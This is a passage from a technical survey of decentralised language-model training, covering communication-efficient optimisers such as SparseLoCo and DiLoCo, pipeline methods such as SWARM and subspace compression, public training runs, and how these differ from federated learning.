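DeMo (decoupled momentum), an optimiser from Nous Research, applies this idea without reducing how often the replicas synchronise. After every training step, each replica cuts its own momentum into small blocks and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each block as a sum of waves. It sends only the largest wave components and keeps the rest for later. When the replicas combine what they have sent, they use only the sign of each entry to decide which way to move a parameter. When Sarfi and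 colleagues removed both the blocks and the transform, the loss rose from 2.83 to 3.48. Either one alone was nearly as good as both, with a loss of 2.87 for the blocks and 2.84 for the transform.

SparseLoCo, the method that Sarfi and colleagues developed, combines sparsification with DiLoCo's long stretches of independent training. Each replica computes its pseudo-gradient Δᵣ as before. It also keeps an error buffer eᵣ, which it updates in each round:

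eᵣ ← βeᵣ + Δᵣ

Δ̂ᵣ = Q(Top-k(eᵣ))

eᵣ ← eᵣ − Δ̂ᵣ

The first line adds the new pseudo-gradient to the old leftovers, which fade by a factor β, usually 0.95. The second picks the k largest entries and quantises them (Q), and the replica sends the result, Δ̂ᵣ. The third removes from the buffer what it has just sent. All replicas then make the same outer step:

θ ← θ − α(1/R) Σ Δ̂ᵣ

Suppose there are two parameters, the replica can send only one value per round, and the pseudo-gradient is always (0.5, 0.3). Ignoring quantisation, the replica sends 0.5 for the first parameter in round one and keeps 0.3 for the second. In round two, the second entry grows to 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.585, while the first is 0.5 again, so the replica sends the second.

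The outer step no longer has a momentum term. When Sarfi and colleagues added top-k selection to DiLoCo and kept its momentum, the results got much worse at high compression. The error buffer, however, is a fading sum of past pseudo-gradients, much like momentum. To test whether it could replace momentum, they first gave each replica its own momentum instead of a shared one. The average of these local momenta is identical to DiLoCo's shared momentum, and the loss was almost the same (2.759 against 2.760). Removing the largest 25% of each local momentum's entries after each round, as error feedback would, barely changed the loss (2.761). Removing momentum altogether raised it to 2.868.

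SparseLoCo does worse if it sends almost nothing. It also does worse if it sends nearly everything, because the buffer then empties after every round and can no longer act as momentum. The best amount to send lies in between, and it increases when the replicas train longer between exchanges.

The table shows results for a model with 512 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens with eight replicas. Each total is the message size multiplied by the number of exchanges.

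| Method | Share of values sent | Message size | Exchanges | Total per replica | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 100% | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,490 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo nearly matched data parallelism while sending about a nine-hundredth as much data. Sarfi and his three co-authors all work at or with Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, so they have an interest in the outcome, and they ran the competing methods themselves. The advantage over DiLoCo was also much smaller in their largest test, at 2 billion parameters, where SparseLoCo's loss was 2.36 against DiLoCo's 2.37. Even if the losses were equal, SparseLoCo would be preferable because it sends much less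 data.

### Two gigabytes in 70 seconds

Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo with 30 inner steps per round. Lidin and colleagues divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest entries from each. Every entry takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, since 12 bits are enough to number 4,096 places. Per block, that gives

uncompressed: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

compressed: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

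which is 146 times less. Most of what a peer sends is therefore addresses. In theory, about 7.4 bits per position would be enough, but Lidin and colleagues found that an encoding close to this limit added too much overhead. Sarfi and colleagues report getting near the limit in their own experiments at a negligible cost in time.

The model has 72.7 billion parameters, so an uncompressed pseudo-gradient would take up 291 gigabytes. Compression reduces this to 1.99 gigabytes per peer per round. Because peers synchronise only once every 30 inner steps, each uploads about 4,400 times less data than if it sent 32 bits per parameter at every step. Using 500 inner steps and 4-bit values would reduce uploads by roughly as much, but with 30 inner steps the replicas synchronise about 17 times as often, so they have less time to drift apart.

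Lidin and colleagues report that communication among 20 peers took an average of 70 seconds per round, assuming that no peer downloaded faster than 500 Mb/s or uploaded faster than 110 Mb/s. These figures are inconsistent. Each peer uploads its own update to cloud storage and downloads those of the 19 others.

| Transfer | Data | At the stated speeds | At eight times those speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
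| Upload of one update | 1.99 GB | 145 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Download of 19 updates | 37.8 GB | 605 seconds | 76 seconds |

The upload alone would take twice the reported time, and the downloads almost nine times the reported time. A better encoding of the positions would not explain the difference, since the downloads would still take about 400 seconds at the theoretical minimum. Using the run's average of 16.9 contributing peers instead of 20 only reduces the download time to about 500 seconds.

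The published details don't show what caused the gap, but a factor of eight would nearly close it. The speeds may have been in megabytes per second, or they may have applied to each of a peer's eight GPUs, though neither paper mentions either possibility. Sarfi and colleagues describe the same figures as a measurement on a test machine that never exceeded these speeds. They also report an average of 12 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model, for which Lidin and colleagues give 15 peers. With the same compression settings, the downloads would take 49 seconds at 500 Mb/s but only 6 at eight times that speed, so the smaller test has a similar gap. Some peers may also have finished their inner steps early and begun uploading before the 20-minute computing period ended, which would shorten the measured pause.

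The gap affects whether the peers' internet connections count as ordinary. At the stated speeds, with simultaneous uploads and downloads, peers would have spent about 66% of their time computing instead of the reported 94.5%, so the run would have been slower but still possible. If the true speeds were eight times higher, each peer needed about 4 Gb/s for downloads, which few homes or small offices have.

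Downloads also grow with the number of peers, because each peer downloads every other peer's update. With 100 peers, each would download 197 gigabytes per round, which would take 52 minutes at 500 Mb/s. A larger run would need some way to add up the updates before sending them out.

### What it costs in quality

Rare synchronisation makes the model slightly worse for the same amount of training, and the effect grows with the number of replicas. Charles and colleagues measured this more carefully than the original experiment. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, tuned the learning rates and batch size for each, and kept the total amount of text fixed however many replicas shared it. The replicas synchronised every 30 steps. The table gives the difference in loss compared with ordinary data parallelism.

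| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

DiLoCo with a single replica saves no communication, yet it outperformed ordinary training at every model size tested, so the outer optimiser is useful in its own right. Splitting the work across several replicas reduces performance, but less so in larger models.

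A percentage point of loss means little by itself, so it helps to convert it into compute. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss L with N parameters and R replicas:

L ≈ 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × R^0.0116

By this formula, using eight replicas multiplies the loss by 8^0.0116 ≈ 1.024, an increase of 2.4%. To make up for that, the model would have to be 8^(0.0116/0.0985) ≈ 1.28 times as large. Since the training text grows in proportion to the model, compute grows with the square of model size, so the larger model would need about 1.28² ≈ 1.6 times as much compute. Epoch AI reads the same study as showing a 1.5-fold loss of compute between one and eight replicas.

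Epoch AI then estimates that 10,000 nodes would need six times as much compute as centralised training. It does not show its calculation, but the figure matches the assumption that each eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the compute needed by 1.5. Since 10,000 ≈ 8^4.43, the overall multiplier is 1.5^4.43 ≈ 6.0.

Small changes to the starting figure change the result a lot. Starting from 1.4 instead of 1.5 gives 4.4, and starting from 1.6 gives 8.0. Applying the fitted formula directly gives 8.8. All these results come from extending a curve based on one to eight replicas to more than a thousand times as many, and Epoch AI itself calls the calculation naive.

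The formula is also doubtful because it assumes the same penalty for models of every size, while the measured penalty shrinks as models grow. Of the four formulas that Charles and colleagues tried, it was the worst at predicting results for a held-out model size. They also fitted a separate curve for each number of replicas, and these curves implied that the penalty would vanish at around 4 billion parameters with four replicas and around 10 billion with eight. The prediction for four replicas failed, as the loss was still 0.18% higher than with data parallelism at 4 billion parameters and 0.29% higher at 10 billion. The small rise between those sizes may be noise, because these were single runs with predicted rather than tuned settings.

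Batch size is a more practical difficulty. Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch size grows roughly as the number of replicas to the power of 0.34. With 10,000 replicas it would be about 23 times as large as with one, so each would process less than a four-hundredth as much text per step as a lone replica. Many GPUs would have too little to do. A sensible project would group machines with fast links between them into larger replicas, so 10,000 machines might form only a few hundred replicas.

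### More than eight replicas

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Sarfi and colleagues report results with up to 32 replicas. The table shows the final loss for their 512-million-parameter model, with SparseLoCo at its best compression setting in each case. Data parallelism reached a loss of 2.69.

| Inner steps | Method | 8 replicas | 16 replicas | 32 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | DiLoCo | 2.76 | 2.77 | 2.82 |
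| 15 | SparseLoCo | 2.70 | 2.74 | 2.77 |
| 50 | DiLoCo | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| 50 | SparseLoCo | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.88 |
| 100 | DiLoCo | 2.87 | 2.94 | 3.05 |
| 100 | SparseLoCo | 2.82 | 2.88 | 3.02 |

The penalty grows faster here than the formula predicts. Going from 8 to 32 replicas should raise DiLoCo's loss by 1.6%, but it rose by 2.2% with 15 inner steps, 4.3% with 50 and 6.3% with 100. SparseLoCo starts from a lower loss in every row, but its loss rises at a similar rate. Converting the gaps into compute with the exponent from Charles and colleagues' formula gives a nearly sixfold loss of compute for DiLoCo and a fourfold loss for SparseLoCo at 32 replicas and 50 inner steps. Epoch AI estimated that a sixfold loss would occur only at 10,000 nodes.

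The conversion is rough because the two teams trained on different text. The test was also hard for DiLoCo, because the run had only about 2,445 training steps. Replicas that synchronised every 50 steps therefore did so fewer than 50 times, compared with more than 6,000 rounds for Covenant-72B.

Model size seems to make the biggest difference. Sarfi and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 replicas and 50 inner steps. Its loss was 1.3% higher with DiLoCo than with data parallelism, and 0.9% higher with SparseLoCo, compared with 6.7% and 4.1% for the smaller model. By the same conversion, the larger model's penalties are equivalent to a 1.3-fold and a 1.2-fold loss of compute. Estimating the penalty for a 70-billion-parameter model with thousands of replicas therefore requires extrapolating both to more replicas, which increase the penalty, and to a larger model, which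 reduces it.

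## Splitting one model across distant machines

When every peer holds a full copy of the model, adding peers speeds up training but does not reduce the memory each peer needs, which is Cruz's main objection to this method. At 10 bytes per parameter, a full copy of a 100-billion-parameter model needs about 1,000 gigabytes. If 16 machines each hold a sixteenth of it, each needs about 63 gigabytes, which fits on a single 80-gigabyte A100.

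Machines that each hold part of a model have to communicate throughout every training step. Pluralis gives the example of a 7.5-billion-parameter model with one layer on each machine. A sequence of 4,096 tokens produces 67 megabytes of activations at every boundary between machines, and sending them takes more than 5 seconds at 100 Mb/s. An RTX 3090 gaming card does its share of the computing in about 0.05 seconds, so sending takes roughly a hundred times as long.

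### SWARM: several machines for every stage

*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) assigns several machines to each stage, or group of consecutive layers, so that a split model can keep running when machines drop out. Small programs called trainers, which need no GPU, route the data through the stages.

1. A trainer looks up which machines currently serve the next stage.
2. It sends its microbatch to the machine that has spent the least total time on earlier requests. A machine that works twice as fast therefore gets twice as many microbatches.
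3. If the machine doesn't respond, the trainer bans it for a few minutes and tries another one in the same stage.
4. Gradients travel back through the stages in the same way. Once a stage has collected enough of them, its machines average their gradients and update their layers.

If each machine is available 95% of the time, a 16-stage pipeline with one machine per stage has every stage running only 44% of the time. With three machines per stage, every stage has at least one machine available (1 − 0.05³)¹⁶ ≈ 99.8% of the time.

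Losing machines still slows the pipeline, so SWARM moves machines from the least busy stage to the busiest every few minutes. Ryabinin and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on 32 hours of real machine arrivals and departures. With rebalancing every five minutes, the pipeline reached 96% of the best possible throughput, versus 83% without rebalancing. The gap grew over time, reaching 89% versus 45% in the last hour.

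They also trained a real model for about four weeks on 400 interruptible T4s, which are cheap, fairly slow cloud GPUs. Its learning curve was similar to that of a conventional run on 128 A100s. The model was unusual in reusing the same parameters in 16 successive layers, so it needed as much computing as a 13-billion-parameter model but had only about 1 billion parameters to synchronise. With this design, the T4s reached 92% of the throughput they would have had on a perfect network. With ordinary layers, T4s reached 46% and A100s 32%. The A100s lost more because they finished their work sooner and then waited for data.

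### Why wider layers suit slow links

Ryabinin and colleagues argue that slow links matter less as models grow. They base this on a model's width d, the number of values that represent each token between layers.

A typical layer has about 12d² parameters, and each takes part in 2 FLOP per token in the forward pass. A stage with L layers therefore performs 24Ld² FLOP per token but sends only d numbers to the next stage:

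computation per number sent = 24Ld² ÷ d = 24Ld

Doubling the width of a model's layers quadruples the computation but only doubles the traffic between machines. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law, after the principle in physics, because multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations while the result has only n² entries. Data parallelism lacks this advantage because its computation and its gradients both grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

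They tested the argument on V100 GPUs connected at 500 Mb/s. The table gives the share of time the GPUs spent computing.

| Round-trip delay | BERT base, a small model | Width 4,096 | Width 12,288, as in GPT-3 | Width 4,096, three layers per stage, 8-bit activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 18% | 32% | 82% | 90% |
| 100 milliseconds | 3% | 15% | 60% | 72% |
| 200 milliseconds | 2% | 10% | 49% | 59% |

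The first three models had one layer per machine. Three layers of width 4,096 involve as much computation per number sent as one layer of width 12,288. The last two columns should therefore be similar, with an advantage for the last one because its numbers are smaller, and the measurements fit this prediction.

The same formula gives the link speed a stage needs so that sending takes no longer than computing. For a stage with L layers of width d, on a GPU that achieves F FLOP per second and sends b bits per number, the required speed is bF ÷ 24Ld, so it doubles if the GPU is twice as fast. A stage with four layers of width 5,120, on a GPU that achieves 50 trillion FLOP per second and sends 32-bit numbers, needs about 3.3 Gb/s, far more than most homes have.

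*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) applies the square-cube law to Pluralis's system and concludes that larger models should be easier to train over the internet. It assumes that the number of layers per stage doesn't fall as the model gets wider, which requires GPUs with more memory. At 10 bytes per parameter, a 24-gigabyte card can hold seven layers of width 5,120 but only one of width 12,288. With the wider model, the card does about a third as much computation for each number it sends. Wider models are therefore harder to train over the internet for a project that already fills its contributors' GPU memory, unless it moves some of the data off the GPU.

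### Protocol Models: keeping activations in a small subspace

A project can also send less data. Rounding activations to 8 bits, as SWARM does, only reduces them to a quarter of their 32-bit size, and stronger compression tends to harm training because the errors pass into every later layer. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025), a Pluralis paper first called *Protocol Models*, avoids these errors by designing the model so that its activations are easy to compress.

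Their method relies on the fact that a transformer, the standard design for language models, keeps a running total. Each layer adds two contributions to the activations X that it receives:

Xₗ₊₁ = Xₗ + AₗVₗ + HₗWₗ

Aₗ and Hₗ are results computed inside layer l, and Vₗ and Wₗ are the matrices that turn them into outputs. If the rows of Vₗ and Wₗ in every layer lie in the same small subspace, so does everything the layers add.

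Suppose, for example, that activations have two entries and every layer can add only multiples of (0.6, 0.8). If one layer adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and the next adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8), the total is 5 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3, 4). A machine can send just the 5, and a receiver that has stored the direction (0.6, 0.8) can recover both entries exactly.

In a real model, the subspace has k dimensions, and every machine stores a matrix U that describes it. The running total begins with vectors for the tokens and their positions, which don't fit into such a small space. Ramasinghe and colleagues therefore give every machine a fixed table of these starting vectors and let training adjust them only within the subspace. With E for the fixed part, the sender computes the compressed activations C and the receiver restores X:

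C = (X − E)U

X = CUᵀ + E

Machines now send k numbers per token instead of d. They can compress the gradients they send back in the same way. The output matrices of earlier layers can write only into the subspace, so the part of the gradient outside it doesn't affect what those layers learn.

Ramasinghe and colleagues call the method lossless, and no information is lost in transmission. Any drawback comes from restricting what the model can represent. They argue that the restriction does little harm because these matrices drift towards a low-dimensional form during ordinary training, as they observed in a 2-billion-parameter model. They also let the subspace shift slowly during training. In their experiments, models trained over 80 Mb/s links with up to 100 times less traffic learned as well as models trained over 100 Gb/s datacentre links. One of the models trained over slower links was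 an 8-billion-parameter Llama model split across four regions.

The method also limits the choice of architecture. When Pluralis rearranged the layers to make training more stable, a normalisation step at the end of each layer pushed the activations out of the subspace. The team had to freeze that step's adjustable settings to make the compression exact again.

### Pluralis's two public runs

Pluralis has used subspace compression in two public training runs, both with SWARM-style routing.

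| | First run (2025) | Second run (14 May to 23 June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.5 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Contributed hardware | More than 1,700 consumer GPUs over the run | 330 machines, about 60 at a time |
| Training tokens | 36 billion | 500 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 5 | 58 |
| Training compute | About 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²² FLOP |
| Final training loss | 2.75 | 2.41 |

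The first run lasted just over three weeks and had 303 active participants, many with connections slower than 100 Mb/s. Compression cut the activations for one sequence from 537 to about 5 megabits. Averaging the gradients within each stage was less reliable, and some machines exchanged data with only a tenth of their peers. The run also exposed a weakness in SWARM's original routing, which sent work to new machines first to measure their speed. A stream of slow machines joining and leaving therefore delayed all the others. Pluralis moved new machines to the back of the queue.

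The second run was much larger, using about half the compute of INTELLECT-1. Its published figures are consistent with one another. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, fairly close to the measured total. Training for 60,000 steps of 8.4 million tokens gives about 500 billion tokens. An unrestricted model with the same dimensions would have had about 12 billion parameters, so "8 billion" is the size after the subspace restriction.

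Each machine in a stage now updated its own copy of the layers instead of averaging gradients with the others at every step. Every 20 steps, the machines averaged 5% of the parameters in the background, so averaging all of them took 400 steps. Because the copies differed in the meantime, a trainer had to send each gradient back through the same machines that had handled the forward pass. When Avraham and colleagues let trainers choose new machines for the backward pass in a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, the loss was about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps.

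With activations compressed 100-fold, bandwidth was no longer the bottleneck. The compressed activations for one sequence took up 6.7 megabits, which a contributor with the median download speed of 703 Mb/s could receive in about 10 milliseconds. Machines in the middle stages still spent 139 milliseconds waiting for data for every 276 they spent computing, so most of the wait must have come from network delay and queues. Contributors with the longest delays processed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest, though they also tended to have weaker GPUs. Bandwidth above the required 200 Mb/s made no visible difference.

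Overall, the system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of theoretical computing power as a cluster of H100s training Llama 3.1 8B. It kept up this rate while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many machines left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps.

Outsiders supplied less of this computing than the 330 machines suggest. Pluralis alone ran the first and last stages, which held 12 of the 32 layers and had about 30% of the theoretical computing power. It also ran four machines in each of the five middle stages. If those were as fast as its other machines, Pluralis provided more than half of the total. No contributor held the whole model, but Pluralis had machines in every stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a way to prevent participants from ever assembling the whole model.

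The contributors' machines were not typical home computers either. Each needed a GPU with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, plus 80 gigabytes of RAM to hold the optimiser's data and free space on the GPU. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of RAM, which suggests that many of the consumer GPUs were in servers.

Avraham and colleagues judge the model by its training loss, because they wanted to test the system rather than produce a leading model. The loss stayed slightly above that of a reference run in a single cluster. The reference run used the same compression and averaging and stopped after 27,000 steps, so the comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm over that period, but not how the compression affected the loss. Pluralis planned the learning rate schedule for 154,900 steps but stopped training at 60,000, when the rate was still about 63% of its peak. Finishing the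 schedule would probably have lowered the loss.

### Orion-100B

Macrocosmos applied the same general approach to Orion-100B, a model more than ten times as large. It used 48 A100s, arranged as three replicas of 16 stages each. Each replica took about 10 inner steps before the machines holding the same layers synchronised, much as in DiLoCo.

*ResBM* (2026) introduces the company's method for compressing activations, which makes them 64 times narrower at every boundary between stages. According to Cruz, this reduced each transfer from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes. At the median upload speed of 856 Mb/s, the time per transfer fell from about 1.3 seconds to 0.02.

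Cruz reports that the GPUs averaged 30.8% of their theoretical speed, which he equates to about 65% of the speed of the same GPUs in one place. This seems to cover only the time spent training. The run processed 1.1 billion tokens in about two days and spent 82% of that time training, so it processed about 7,800 tokens per second while training. For a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 A100s, that is about 31% of theoretical speed, in line with his figure. If the same GPUs in one place would have lost almost no time to synchronisation, Orion-100B ran at about 53% of their speed once the time not spent training is included.

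Cruz expected that running 100 inner steps between exchanges instead of 10 would raise the share of time spent training to 98% without harming the model. He had not tested this on Orion-100B, and in the DiLoCo experiments on smaller models, longer gaps between exchanges raised the loss.

The run was far too short to produce a good model. It used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than half as much as Pluralis's first run, to train a model 13 times as large. Cruz shows 28 cycles of training and synchronisation, so each replica made only about 280 updates. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model of this size would need 2 trillion tokens, which would take the same 48 GPUs about ten years. Macrocosmos stopped the run because of the cost and describes it as a test of whether the system works. The loss fell steadily and the replicas stayed consistent, so the test succeeded, but it can't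 show whether the compression would harm a fully trained model.

### Dividing a model by experts

Mixture-of-experts models can save memory without constant communication between machines. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* proposes a method called SPES, in which every peer keeps all the experts but trains only those assigned to it, along with the parameters that all tokens use. Peers train independently for a while, then exchange only the parts they have trained.

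The memory saving comes from the optimiser. A peer stores four values for each parameter it trains: the parameter, its gradient and two running averages. For an expert it doesn't train, it needs only the parameters themselves. With S shared parameters, E parameters in all the experts and Eᵢ in those assigned to peer i, the peer stores

4S + E + 3Eᵢ

values. Suppose a model has 1 billion shared parameters and 8 billion in its experts, and eight peers divide the experts equally. Each peer stores 4 + 8 + 3 = 15 billion values, compared with 36 billion if it trained the whole model. Adding peers can never bring this below 12 billion, because everyone still needs a copy of every expert. SPES therefore lowers the memory floor but, unlike a pipeline, doesn't remove it.

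Training only some of the experts on each peer also wastes some of the training text, because a peer's tokens often go to experts that it isn't training, and those experts learn nothing from them. To reduce this waste, SPES begins with a warm-up period in which peers regularly merge the parameters of similar experts, so that each expert benefits from text on several machines.

In the SPES team's comparison, each peer needed 35 gigabytes of memory, compared with 55 for DiLoCo. That fits on a 48-gigabyte professional card but is slightly more than the 32 gigabytes of an RTX 5090.

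## How decentralised training differs from federated learning and its relatives

All the methods described so far assume that the training text can go to any machine with room for it. Hospitals, banks and phone makers often can't share their data this freely because it is confidential. Federated learning lets them train a shared model while the data stay where they are. It is easy to confuse with decentralised training because the two use almost the same procedure.

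### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, while working at Google. They wanted to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones, which can include passwords, without collecting any of it. In their definition, a central server coordinates many devices, called clients, that together train one model. Each client keeps its data and sends the server only an update to the model.

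Their algorithm, federated averaging, repeats three steps.

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters θ.
2. Each chosen client k trains on its own nₖ examples, usually for many steps, and ends up with parameters θₖ.
3. The server averages the results, giving more weight to clients with more data:

θ ← Σ (nₖ/n) θₖ

Here n is the total number of examples that the chosen clients hold. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, a client with 900 examples moves it to 0.90, and a client with 100 examples moves it to 1.10. The new value is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 1.10 = 0.92, whereas an unweighted average would leave it at 1.00.

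With Δₖ = θ − θₖ for each client's pseudo-gradient, the same rule reads

θ ← θ − Σ (nₖ/n) Δₖ

Apart from how it weights each client's contribution, federated averaging is equivalent to DiLoCo's outer step with a learning rate of 1 and no momentum. For the inner steps, DiLoCo uses AdamW, while McMahan and colleagues used plain SGD. The methods are similar because DiLoCo's developers drew on McMahan and colleagues' paper on mobile phones, which they credit.

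McMahan and colleagues also showed why every round has to begin from shared parameters. They trained two small digit-recognition models, each on a separate set of 600 images, and averaged the models' parameters. The averaged model performed badly when the two had started from different random parameters, but better than either of them when they had started from the same ones.

### Data that must stay put

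The two approaches differ in purpose. A federated project uses scattered machines because they hold the data. A decentralised project uses them because it has no better ones, and it can send any text to any machine. With a large enough datacentre, the decentralised project could train there instead, but a federation of hospitals would still be unable to pool its patients' records.

The organiser of a decentralised run can shuffle the text so that every peer gets a similar mixture, and can give a missing peer's share to someone else. In federated learning, each client holds only the data its owner produced, and those data become unavailable when the client drops out. Absences can also follow a pattern. McMahan and colleagues point out that speakers of American and British English probably charge their phones at different times, so the mix of language available for training changes over the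 day.

Updates can reveal the training data even when the data stay with the client. In a simple model with one parameter per word, the update shows which words a user typed, since only those parameters change. Updates to a large neural network are harder to read, but *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that reconstruct training examples from them. Clients can add random noise to limit what an update reveals about any one record, a technique called differential privacy, but this can make the model considerably worse. A decentralised run on public web text has no private training data to protect.

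Kryś and colleagues list access to private data, such as conversations and car telemetry, among the possible benefits of decentralised training. This benefit comes from federated learning's practice of leaving data with their owners, so a decentralised project gets it only if it does the same and accepts the resulting difficulties.

The number of participants is a less reliable way to tell federated from decentralised training. McMahan and colleagues expected a huge number of phones, each taking part in a few rounds a day while charging and connected to Wi-Fi, and uploading at no more than 1 megabyte per second. At that speed, the 40-gigabyte update of a 10-billion-parameter model would take 11 hours to upload. But federations of institutions, known as cross-silo federations, may have only three or four members, each with a supercomputer.

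Federated learning and permissionless training have to deal with almost opposite threats. Members of a federation mainly want protection from the server and from one another, so they may use secure aggregation, which lets the server see the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. They also run other people's code next to their confidential data, and for this Kotevska and colleagues favour a system in which reviewers sign each program and each site decides which reviewers to trust. A permissionless training run has to protect the model from its participants, which is easier when every peer's update can be inspected.

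### Geo-distributed learning, gossip, volunteer computing and shared inference

Dong and colleagues describe geo-distributed machine learning as training across one operator's datacentres to serve users quickly and comply with local rules on data. The operator leaves the data in the regions where they arise. Gaia, an early system of this kind, reduces traffic between datacentres by not sending insignificant gradients. This approach looks much like organisational training, but a firm that spreads training across sites because it is short of electricity can copy its text to every site.

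Peer-to-peer or gossip learning replaces the central server with direct exchanges between machines. In a simple version, each machine averages its parameters with one neighbour at a time. If four machines hold the values 1, 3, 5 and 7, averaging in pairs gives 2, 2, 6 and 6, and then averaging across the pairs gives every machine 4, the mean of the original values. With many machines and random partners, the values only approach the mean, so the replicas always differ slightly. Gossip is a communication method that both federated and decentralised projects can use.

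Volunteer computing projects such as Folding@home split a scientific problem into independent work units. A volunteer's computer downloads a unit, works on it alone and returns the result. The project can check the result by giving the same unit to another volunteer, and losing a unit doesn't hold up work on the others. Kryś and colleagues warn that AI training is a very different workload. Each training step depends on the one before, so the machines have to keep combining their results.

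In shared inference, volunteers jointly run an already trained model. Petals spreads the layers of BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, over machines that pass activations along as in pipeline parallelism. Dong and colleagues list Petals with decentralised training methods and report a test on 27 assorted GPUs. Petals also lets users fine-tune (adapt a trained model with further training), but the shared layers don't change, so the machines need no memory for gradients or running averages. BLOOM takes up 352 gigabytes at 2 bytes (16 bits) per parameter, while training it at 10 bytes per parameter would need about 1,760 gigabytes.

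| Approach | What cannot move | What the machines exchange | How often | Whom participants must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | The data | Parameters or updates | Once per round, after many local steps | The server, at least partly |
| Decentralised training | The machines | Updates, or activations if the model is split | Every few dozen or hundred steps for updates; constantly for activations | The organiser, or a system that checks peers' work |
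| Geo-distributed learning | Much of the data | Gradients | Often within a site, less between sites | The operator of all the sites |
| Gossip learning | Depends on the project | Parameters, with a few neighbours | After some local training | The neighbours |
| Volunteer computing | The machines | Work units and results | Once per unit | The project, which can check results |
| Shared inference (Petals) | The machines | Activations | For every token | The machines that process the user's text |

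### Photon: federated pre-training on public text

Most work on federated language models adapts existing models. Photon, a system from the University of Cambridge and the company Flower Labs, does pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from scratch. It is designed for organisations with a few good GPUs each (Sani, Iacob and colleagues, *Photon*, 2024). Each client receives text from a private data source, trains a full copy of the model and sends its parameters to a server. The server averages the pseudo-gradients and passes the result to an outer optimiser, as in DiLoCo. The server can also use secure aggregation, and either a member organisation or a trusted third party can host it. In an earlier version, described in *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* (2024), clients can connect or disconnect at any time.

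Sani and colleagues used their system, Photon, to train a 7-billion-parameter model on four clients in Utah, Texas, Quebec and Maharashtra, each with eight H100s. The model reached a perplexity of 13.8, compared with 16.6 for a centralised run with the same resources. With 10 Gb/s links, Photon took 95.6 hours to reach the perplexity that conventional training reached in 147.9 hours. But 97 of those 147.9 hours went on communication, so on a fast datacentre network conventional training would have taken little more than 51 hours, about half as long as Photon.

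The lower final perplexity is surprising because the careful DiLoCo experiments found that splitting a run among several replicas usually reduces quality slightly. Sani and colleagues attribute the result to their combination of small batches and high learning rates. Alternatively, the centralised run may not have used the best settings.

They also report that Photon trained a 125-million-parameter model about twice as fast as DiLoCo. For the comparison, they lowered DiLoCo's outer learning rate from its usual 0.7 to 0.1 because higher rates made training diverge. At 0.1, with DiLoCo's momentum, the first outer step moves the shared model by only 19% of the replicas' average change, and later steps approach 100%. Plain federated averaging applies 100% from the start, so DiLoCo's slow start may explain part of the difference in speed.

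The main Photon runs were decentralised training, judged by their purpose. The clients trained on C4, a public collection of web pages that Sani and colleagues divided at random into 64 equal parts. Anyone could have put all of it in one datacentre. Sani and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to real federated conditions, in which clients had different kinds of text, such as scientific papers, Wikipedia and novels. Training went about as well as with evenly mixed text when every client took part in each round, but the results fluctuated more when only some did. These texts were public too, so the experiment tested uneven data but not confidentiality.

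### Federations with data that really cannot move

Three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, tested federated training on Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters, according to Kotevska and colleagues. For the test, they used scientific papers published after Meta had trained the models, split evenly among the three sites. The laboratories then moved the system to classified machines and trained models on proprietary data that none of them could send to the others, exchanging only parameters.

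This run clearly meets the definition of federated learning, but it further trained models that Meta had already built in a datacentre. For the test runs, Kotevska and colleagues report how fast the machines processed text but not how good the models became. They also acknowledge that nobody has properly measured how much information shared parameters leak at this scale.

The same paper describes a federation of four supercomputers with more than 1,700 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Each site trained with software suited to its own chips and exchanged only parameters, which avoids much of the difficulty of combining chips from different makers. The sites fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on different kinds of chemistry problem, and after eight rounds the shared model had a lower loss than any site's own model. The machines were reserved for the same hours. Without reservations,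 waiting in each site's job queue could take longer than the training itself.

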